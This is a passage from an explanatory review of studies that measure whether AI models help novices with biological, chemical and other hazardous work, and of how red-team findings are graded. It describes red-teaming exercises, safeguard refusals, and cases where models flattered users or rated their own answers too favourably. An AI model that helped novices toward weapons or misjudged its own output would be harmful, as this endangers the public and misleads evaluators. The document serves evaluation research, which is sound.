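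The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons favour the beginners. Extra time can't fully explain the results of beginners with models, because beginners without models had just as long and scored only 5.1 per cent on virology and 10.4 per cent on pathogens. But a specialist with 90 minutes and a model might have beaten everyone. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says that a model can in some cases approximate years of biology study in hours. That interpretation is generous, because it relies on multiple-choice scores and a comparison with specialists who had little time.

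### Why the models did better alone

On most task sets where both were scored, the best model working alone beat beginners with access to models. The last column of this table shows the beginners' score divided by the model's.

| Task set | Beginners with models | Model alone | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 70% |
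| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 132% |

Comparing people with the best model is a little unfair to them, since they weren't told which model was best. The beginners' higher score on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people add something to what the model can do alone. The set had 18 questions, so their 27.8 per cent was five right answers, about one more than the best model got. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using the set early.

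On molecular biology, someone who submitted the best model's answer to every question would have scored nearly twice as much as the average participant. At some point, 81 per cent of participants asked the models for direct answers, but 83 per cent tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some beginners relied on the models too little.

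Some arithmetic shows why checking can hurt. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *m*, and a user who overrides it with their own answer is right with probability *q*. Overriding improves on the model's score only if

(chance of overriding a wrong answer) ÷ (chance of overriding a right one) > [*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and a beginner 10 per cent, the beginner must be more than 13.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to score higher than the model alone. A specialist who is right 30 per cent of the time must be more than 3.5 times as likely. These figures assume that a user's own answers are equally good whether or not the model was right. In practice, questions the model gets wrong are probably hard for people too, which would raise both thresholds.

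Subject knowledge improves a person's own answers and makes the model's wrong ones easier to spot. Even with it, people may not reach a strong model's full ability. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's runs without people scored at least as well as half of the biologists who used it.

Poor questions could also explain some of the gap. A participant who asked about only part of a problem may never have seen the answer the model gave when it received the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues say that users were not eliciting the strongest contributions available, but a final score doesn't show whether the user never received the right answer or received it and rejected it.

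Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which makes them a little like the RAND prompting team, who had practice with models but no biology background. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for this group, so the study can't show whether practice narrows the gap.

A model's score when working alone is an imperfect measure of what it can do. On the longest task, which concerned virology, two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The average model-alone score on that task therefore reflects safeguards as well as ability.

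It was also the one task set on which models didn't help the beginners, who averaged 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. Everyone had received the key research paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the right source rather than find it. If so, much of a model's help to beginners on such tasks is in showing them where to look, which a specialist often knows already.

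Safeguards seem to have affected the participants less than the models tested alone. In an automated analysis of written comments, nearly 90 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But the same analysis recorded model refusals for 22 per cent of people in the internet-only condition, so it is safer to conclude only that few participants complained about safeguards.

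Even with models, beginners were poor judges of whether their answers were right. When they said they were completely confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for beginners without models. A developer relying on such testers would have to check most of what they reported.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A correct answer from a model may be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

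The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so the group probably knew more biology than the film and English graduates in the paper-based study. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using a model.

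Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, which means that if models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would have occurred about 76 per cent of the time.

Models could have made beginners much less likely or much more likely to complete the tasks, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not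 a large effect". This is fair if "large" means roughly a tripling of the odds or more.

Subject specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had also expected more, predicting completion rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold gain.

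### Signs of faster progress

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the two groups' success rates for growing cells were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This result deserves less weight than the full comparison, because the people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random selection of those who started.

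Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who fails to start a task is missing from all of its later steps. Using a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for drawing conclusions from this one.

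A modest benefit at each stage is compatible with no visible benefit at the end. Finishing required succeeding at three hard tasks, and only nine people did, so a small advantage on each task would be almost impossible to see in the final results.

### Did the beginners use the models well?

People with access to models averaged 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). Forty per cent of them never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a failed experiment.

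Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better. On the cell-growing task, neither the amount of text they exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success. Hong and colleagues think using a model effectively may take more prompting skill than the participants already had or learned in the training.

The researchers also tested whether people with more experience of language models, or of biology, gained more from having a model. Neither interaction was significant (p = 0.12 for language models and p = 0.27 for biology). These tests bear on which skill helps, but they can't settle it because they covered only one task. The trial had also excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so the participants differed too little in biology experience for its effect to show clearly.

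Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants using models came to think that the models were helping less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner things that written advice does not, which fits the argument that some laboratory know-how is hard to write down.

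How much the models helped also depended on the task. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better prompting might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the models of the time would probably have made others however they were prompted.

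A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that such trials measure both a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it at once. They may understate the danger if many participants are slow to learn, or if other people later build tools that make the same model easier to use. A determined attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

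### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In a smaller trial, the task was instead too easy. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Both groups had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

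Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26 per cent of the time.

Those who failed could try again. The researchers report that four out of five people eventually succeeded with the model and three out of five without it. But they also say that only one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two, not three.

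Neither total shows what beginners can do alone, because specialists helped people who were stuck. The specialists could help them work on another prompt, but tried not to give away the next step. The pilot can't show whether this help improved the beginners' questions, because it had no group that went without help.

The researchers' observations are more informative than their scores. In early trial runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see video, and it repeatedly told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. Beginners have to read the whole answer because, unlike specialists, they can't skim it for the part that matters.

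### From 56 workable plans to 29

Many readers took the Active Site result as a sign that hands-on skill was the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, tests this using the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on one part of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. A model should have been able to help with this part, because all the necessary information was on a computer.

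Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as though most people had planned correctly and then failed in the lab.

But many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

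| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 12 ÷ 56 = 21% | 12 ÷ 29 = 41% |

Both columns have the same number of successes, but the rate nearly doubles because the recount excludes people who could not have succeeded however skilled they were in the laboratory. By this count, 31 people failed at planning, 17 failed at laboratory work, and another 17 never requested any materials.

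Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate "could be as high as" 41 per cent, and their caution is justified. With only 29 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 59 per cent. People who plan well may also be better at laboratory work, in which case a correct plan would have helped the others less. The recount also uses each person's last attempt, so someone who had a workable plan, made a mistake carrying it out in the lab and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

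If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is generous, but it shows how much a model's mistakes on one computer-based step could have reduced the number of successes. The recount doesn't overturn the trial's main result, a comparison of people with and without models, but it weakens the inference that better models couldn't help beginners because what they still lacked was hands-on skill.

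It also changes what the trial shows about subject knowledge. A molecular biologist would probably have noticed that the materials were wrong before starting any lab work, but the beginners couldn't, and many of them acted on the models' errors in the laboratory.

### Newer models and poor questions

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also handle poorly written prompts much better. Future trials could therefore find larger gains, even if the participants are no more skilled.

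Newer models have since overtaken those used for Zhang and colleagues' scores, the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot. The Los Alamos model dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, compares two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. It reports improvements from one to the other and areas where models still fall short. But it tests models working alone, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models.

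Whether better models will close the gap between the model-alone score and the beginner's score depends on what causes it. If beginners fall short because they ask poor questions, a model that handles such questions well should bring them closer to its full ability. But a better model could widen the gap if the cause is that beginners override good answers.

Suppose a beginner overrides a random quarter of a model's answers and is right on 10 per cent of those. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the beginner scores 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5 per cent, 12.5 points below the model. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the beginner scores 70 per cent, 20 points below the model. The beginner does much better with the second model, but a test that relied on this person would underestimate that model by more.

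It will be hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check whether faster tests of models alone still predict what people can do. Adding another model costs little once a trial has recruited its participants, so a future trial could give some beginners an old model and others a new one. Comparing the two groups would directly measure how much of the new model's improvement beginners can use.

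### Amazon's test in four domains

Most of this research has been on biology, and results from one field may not carry over to another. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using one unreleased model. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Participants wrote attack plans, and nobody carried out any part of them.

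The biology, chemistry and radiation exercises were open to people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree. The nuclear exercise required no coursework and excluded anyone who had taken more than two courses in nuclear science.

Each domain had three groups of participants. One group planned without the model for a day and revised the plan with it on a second day. Another only planned without the model, and the third had the model from the start. The researchers tried to give the groups similar levels of experience with language models, which is not done in many trials.

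| Domain | Revised with the model | No model | Model from the start | Instruction rated expert-level | Gain confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

The groups in the table add up to 531 people, although Gupta and colleagues report a total of 527. With about 45 people using the model from the start and about 90 planning without it, a comparison within one domain could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. In practice, the difference had to be larger to be reliably detected, because the researchers corrected for measuring many outcomes.

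A gain counted as confirmed only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared on the same measure both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological domain met these conditions. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test found no gains above the threshold.

This rule protects against false alarms, but it could miss a real danger, because a model can be useful to an attacker if it helps with either writing a plan or improving one. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, which the combined rule would count as no gain.

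Another flaw is that people in the revision comparison got four more hours as well as the model, and no group got the extra time without the model. Some of any improvement could therefore have come from a second look at the plan. Requiring a gain in the other comparison partly makes up for this.

The chemical results resemble the gap in Zhang and colleagues' study. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical plans written with it, yet using the model did not improve the plans enough to count as a gain. Beginners may have failed to use good advice, or people without the model may have found nearly as good advice online. Grading plans written by the model alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

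### Why test people with a little training?

Gupta and colleagues left out people with no scientific training because they thought such people would face too many obstacles to act on a model's guidance, so even a very capable model would add little risk. They left out people with more training because those people could plan an attack without help. Most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model creates new attackers, and experts would not count as new.

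This is a sensible choice for answering that one question. The researchers also argue that including experts would mix up what they already knew with what the model had added. This argument is less convincing, because a randomised comparison is meant to separate the two by showing how much experts know without the model. Leaving experts out avoids the cost of recruiting them, but it also means that the study can't detect a large gain among people who start with more skill.

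The assumption about untrained people also needs testing. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants probably wouldn't have met Amazon's minimum for biology, yet with models the group outscored specialists on some written questions. Answering written questions is much easier than carrying out a plan, and even a little training may make a large difference in a laboratory. But studies that require at least one college course can't measure that difference, because they exclude people with less training.

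## Who can judge how severe a finding is?

Judging a model's answer can require subject knowledge even when getting the answer does not. In the Amazon study, non-experts questioned the model and specialists graded the plans.

### Alarming answers and dull ones

An answer can look alarming and still be wrong. After RAND's planning exercise, Mouton and colleagues described four of the more problematic outputs in the chat logs. One suggested ways to evade restrictions on drones, but part of the advice was useless because the model had apparently confused small commercial drones with military ones. Someone who knew nothing about drones would probably have thought that part was sound.

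An answer can also seem dull but still be important. For example, an explanation of why a routine laboratory step keeps failing may not mention weapons, but it could be the one piece of information an attacker lacks.

In the following invented example, a red team collects 200 suspicious answers, ten of which are serious. Two graders sort them.

| Grader | Serious answers reported (of 10) | Other answers reported (of 190) | Total reported | Share that are serious |
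|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | 6 | 57 | 63 | 10% |
| Specialist | 9 | 6 | 15 | 60% |

The non-specialist reports more than six times as many hazards as there are and still misses four of the ten. If the correct severity score is 90 out of 100 for each serious answer and 10 for each of the others, the average should be 18 for the non-specialist's list and 58 for the specialist's. A non-specialist who assumes every reported answer is serious and scores it 90 overstates the average severity fivefold. The red team has also failed at its main task if the worst answer is among the four missed.

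Poor grading can also bias a comparison between testers. If skilled prompters tend to get dramatic but flawed answers, and biologists get undramatic ones that would work, a non-specialist grader will favour the prompters. Subject knowledge would then appear to add little because the graders lacked it.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic that ran into this problem. The researchers paid 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to make a chatbot behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4.

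Some workers asked for technical help, such as instructions for building a bomb. The researchers were not sure that these workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to tell whether the replies were harmful. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attempts that needed expert assessment. They had also asked workers to rate how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear pattern in the ratings.

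Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance agreement. Kappa between the reviewers and the person who had made the attempt was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Kappa among the reviewers alone was 0.55 on success or failure.

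The workers' judgements also shaped the automated scores. At each turn, workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices. If workers tended to choose replies that sounded dangerous over replies that would have helped an attacker, the scoring model probably learned to score replies the same way.

### How wording changes a harm rating

Even one person's ratings can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. In 281 cases, the same person had rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and in 16.7 per cent of these the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version worded in different technical language.

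A reactor engineer would presumably have recognised the two requests as the same. But the study did not compare specialists with other people, so it can't show that subject knowledge makes ratings more consistent. It also covered only three pairs of equivalent requests, and participants rated the requests, not a model's answers.

Adding more raters may not solve the problem, because the errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

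### How specialist grading works

RAND had biology specialists make the technical judgements and security specialists make the operational ones. This guards against judging a plan feasible when it depends on impossible biology. The judges included a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people who worked in biotechnology investment.

The judges' meeting followed the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. Each judge had already scored the plans alone. The judge who gave a plan the lowest score spoke first, then the one who gave it the highest, and then the others added anything new. This order lets a judge who has noticed a fatal flaw explain it before the group settles on a view.

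Mouton and colleagues found that the judges had mostly agreed from the start, and suggested that future panels discuss only large differences. But scores fell after the discussion by an average of more than twice the gap between mixed teams with a model and mixed teams without one. An equal fall for every plan would not distort a comparison between teams, but it would change how dangerous the plans look.

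The graders in OpenAI's 2024 trial did not know who had used GPT-4, so expecting the model to help could not easily bias their scores. But blinding is rarely complete, and people with the model wrote longer answers, which may have revealed that they had used it. A virologist with more than ten years' experience of assessing dangerous research scored the answers, a second specialist confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Confirming a score is a weaker check than scoring independently, because the second person may be reluctant to overrule the first.

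The scoring guide also included subject knowledge. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, because the mistake would have ruined those later steps. Only someone who knew the procedure could have written that rule, but a less specialised grader could help apply it.

### How far specialists agree

*FUSE* reports how closely specialists agreed when judging chemical and biological hazards. Three specialists independently scored 50 answers for harmfulness without knowing which model had written them. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.85. When they sorted the answers into categories, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68.

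The specialists agreed with each other more than Anthropic's reviewers did in the crowdworker exercise, but they also had a detailed scoring guide. Anthropic's reviewers judged how well someone had made the chatbot "say something bad". Clearer instructions might have helped them agree more, even without any extra knowledge.

Specialists whose scores show high agreement can still disagree about whether a threshold has been passed. The three specialists' average scores were 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 out of 100. If a developer had decided to act when the average passed 40, only two of these averages would have triggered action.

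Unreliable grading also makes it harder for a study to detect differences between testers. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ reliability, so a reliability of 0.85 requires about 18 per cent more people than perfect grading, and 0.5 requires twice as many. Averaging the scores of three graders who each have a reliability of 0.5 raises the overall reliability to 0.75, but only if they make different mistakes.

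Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. If two graders each label a random 90 per cent of answers harmless, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a study of AI-written templates for medical consultations, three clinicians agreed exactly 86.9 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.90 by one statistic and 0.61 by another. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time. Both studies show that qualified people often disagree about open-ended work, though neither was about dangerous capabilities.

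McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the graders were, how they worked and how much they agreed. A developer should also name the statistic it used to measure agreement, because the clinicians' result depended so much on that choice.

Specialists can also agree and be wrong, as the scientists who eventually warned about mirror bacteria were at first. A panel of biologists grading Claude's answers before that warning might have unanimously marked a correct answer about the risk as a mistake.

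### Can a model do the grading?

Specialists are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as graders. In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on common laboratory techniques. Their automated grader matched human experts in preliminary checks, but they said a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous study.

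In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a follow-up published by RAND in April 2026, Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared automated grades for 48 answers to biology questions with grades from three biologists with doctorates. Three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology at college, also graded the answers. Everyone used the specialists' scoring guide.

GPT-4.1, the best automated grader, differed from the specialists' average by 12 per cent of the scale, while the research assistants differed from it by 19 per cent. Adjusting for differences between individual graders shrank the gap between GPT-4.1 and the assistants to 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4.1 the whole scoring guide worked about as well as any of the more elaborate methods the researchers tried.

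The assistants' result suggests that a good scoring guide can replace some of a grader's subject knowledge. But the answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a leading model's. The result is therefore weak evidence that a guide would help as much in grading a strong model, whose error may be a single wrong detail in an otherwise expert reply.

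*FUSE* found larger problems with its automated grader, GPT-4o mini. The grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as the specialists (a rank correlation of 0.63 for harmfulness), but its average harmfulness score was 60 out of 100, compared with their 42. For a single answer, its score could plausibly fall anywhere from 14 points below the specialists' average to 50 above it. It also overstated how well models resisted misuse, by 24 points on a separate scale. A grader like this can help rank models, but a developer could not safely use its scores to decide whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold. GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

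Automated graders seem to do best when a specialist has already made the difficult judgement. In *Asking the Right Questions*, the grader only had to match a model's questions to items on an existing list. The clinicians who reviewed its decisions each found between 91 and 98 per cent of them fully acceptable, but they might have agreed with it less often if they had done the matching themselves first.

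The GPT-5-based grader in *GDPval* matched experts' judgements 65.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less often than experts matched each other's. It matched them less often on output from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own answers too favourably. A developer that grades its model with the same model, or a closely related one, may therefore overestimate the quality of its ordinary work and the severity of its dangerous work.

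Safeguards can also hinder grading by AI models. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) used AI agents to check the facts in a review of this field, and nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject matter. An outside evaluator without special access may have to use a weaker model as a grader because it will read the material.

### When the model knows more than the grader

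*GDPval* found that agreement was highest on the work of less capable models, so grading may become less reliable as models become more dangerous. Cai reported that models had overtaken specialists on several biology tests within two years, in a December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

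Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions were no longer useful for assessing the latest models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk, and specialists are most likely to be unsure of the answers to those tasks.

Suppose a specialist is right on 70 per cent of questions and accepts a model's answer only if it matches their own. If the model is right on 90 per cent of questions, independently of the specialist, the specialist will accept 63 per cent of its answers (0.9 × 0.7). Of every 37 answers rejected, 27 will be correct. A perfect model would still score only 70 per cent, so further progress would barely change the score.

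Real specialists should do better than this, because recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one, and they can look things up. But they can also accept a persuasive mistake that they do not know enough to refute.

The most direct remedy is to test the model's instructions in a laboratory, as Cai's team has done with some AI-written procedures. The results do not depend on a grader's beliefs, but experiments are slow, and nobody can responsibly build a weapon to check an answer. Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins, and success with a stand-in may not carry over to the real hazard.

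Leading specialists could also write a detailed scoring guide in advance, with plenty of time and access to the literature, but graders using it can credit only what its writers foresaw. OpenAI's trial scored innovation separately, which let graders credit approaches missing from the guide, but they still had to be able to recognise a good new idea. Innovation scores were low throughout, possibly because participants had no need to depart from methods they knew would work.

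Graders can also make narrower judgements. Mouton and colleagues proposed dividing RAND's two broad scores into smaller ones, because two plans can both score 4 for different reasons. A virologist could then judge only the virology and leave the engineering to someone else. This helps when no single grader has all the necessary knowledge, as long as some available specialist can answer each question.

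AI safety researchers have also proposed having a second model criticise the first model's answer, so that a person only has to decide whether the criticism is sound. This could help specialists find errors they would have missed. But the second model can also be persuasive and wrong, and two models trained on similar text may share a misconception.

### From a severe output to real-world risk

A correct severity score is still not an estimate of risk. A simple estimate of the risk that a model's output adds is:

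Added risk = number of attempts × (chance of success with the output − chance without it) × harm if an attempt succeeds

An answer's severity score is the same however many people attempt an attack, but the number of additional attacks to expect is not. If an answer raises each attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, it adds 0.04 expected successful attacks when two people try and 1 when fifty do.

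A biologist may be well placed to judge whether a model's answer is correct, but estimating how many people will try to use it takes knowledge of terrorism and crime. Evidence on biological attacks is sparse. RAND's report cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. This suggests that biological attacks have been very difficult to carry out successfully, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones if a model removes some of the difficulty.

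RAND also distinguished "unfortunate" outputs, which contained inappropriate material, from "harmful" ones, which could substantially increase the threat an attacker posed. Its researchers judged none of the outputs harmful, mainly because similar information was already online. To make that judgement, an evaluator has to know what is public and make an assumption about the user, since a beginner might never have found or understood the same information without a model.

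OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, but it was unsure how large an increase in scores would matter in practice. Turner's review is mostly about this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

Some of the disagreement over the transcripts in The New York Times may come from confusing severity with risk. Google's biologists and the newspaper's experts could all have been right, because whether an answer is new, whether it is correct and who could use it are separate questions. A single severity score doesn't show which of these questions the grader was answering.

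## Does the pattern hold in medicine, cybersecurity and social harms?

In biology, beginners with a model usually did worse than the model alone, and the specialists' most persistent advantage was catching errors. Most of those studies were small, so we check here whether other fields show the same pattern. Medicine, cybersecurity and social harms differ in how easily a tester can tell whether an answer is bad. A doctor may need to look up a reference, a hacker often learns within seconds whether an attack worked, and a tester judging whether a remark is degrading has no reference book that can settle the question.

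### Clinicians testing chatbots

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals looked for flaws in ChatGPT. Each team had at least one clinician and one computer scientist or engineer. The teams wrote 376 prompts of the kind a doctor might use, and the researchers ran them through four versions of the chatbot. Medical students reviewed the 1,504 answers and judged 20.1 per cent inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or careless with private information.

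The rate was 25.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, 16.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 20.4 per cent for GPT-4o, the newest version. Nearly half of the prompts (178) drew an inappropriate answer from at least one version. The participants were trying to expose flaws, so these are not error rates for ordinary use.

Chang and colleagues observed that people with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants contributed ways to test the model's limits. Indirect requests were especially revealing. The chatbot could state that a doctor shouldn't leave a patient's medical details in a public place, but it readily drafted a letter about a brain cancer diagnosis for a doctor who planned to leave it in the lobby of the patient's workplace.

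*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar workshop with 46 participants, 18 of whom had clinical backgrounds. In about two hours, 12 mixed groups found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. The groups did not record the adequate answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate. When the organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later, the same model made the same mistake in 27 of 37 attempts.

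Only some of the mistakes in these two exercises took medical training to spot. One chatbot ruled out a type of heart attack because a heart trace looked normal, but a reviewer pointed out that the telltale sign can take hours to appear. Another recommended a knee replacement to a patient whose symptoms suggested a different problem. But anyone could see the mistake when a chatbot gave a due date of 30 November for a woman whose last period began on 1 September. A chatbot also praised the improvement between two X-rays that were the same image. Spotting that mistake took no medical knowledge, although it may have taken a clinician to think of the test.

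Neither exercise had a comparison group without clinicians. Balazadeh and colleagues say that clinicians can find problems that developers might not recognise. The knee example makes this plausible, but they did not test it. An inexpensive test would be to give engineers the 1,504 ChatGPT answers and count how many of the 303 inappropriate ones they identify.

Reviewers with more expertise can be more lenient. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, six raters, some specialists and some trainees, judged chatbots' answers to 40 cases without knowing which chatbot had written them. The specialists were five times as likely as the trainees to call an answer harmless. The researchers suspect that the specialists overlooked inaccurate information, but they may instead have known which inaccuracies would not hurt a patient. With six raters, one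 lenient specialist could also account for much of the gap.

Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment where 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers had not warned them that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but led some of them to make mistakes.

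### What the chatbot knew and what the public got

*MedRiskEval* (2025) points out that both clinician exercises took the expert's perspective. Patients may leave out details that a doctor would mention, and they are less likely to notice a bad answer. A University of Oxford study measured how much this matters.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be the cause and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

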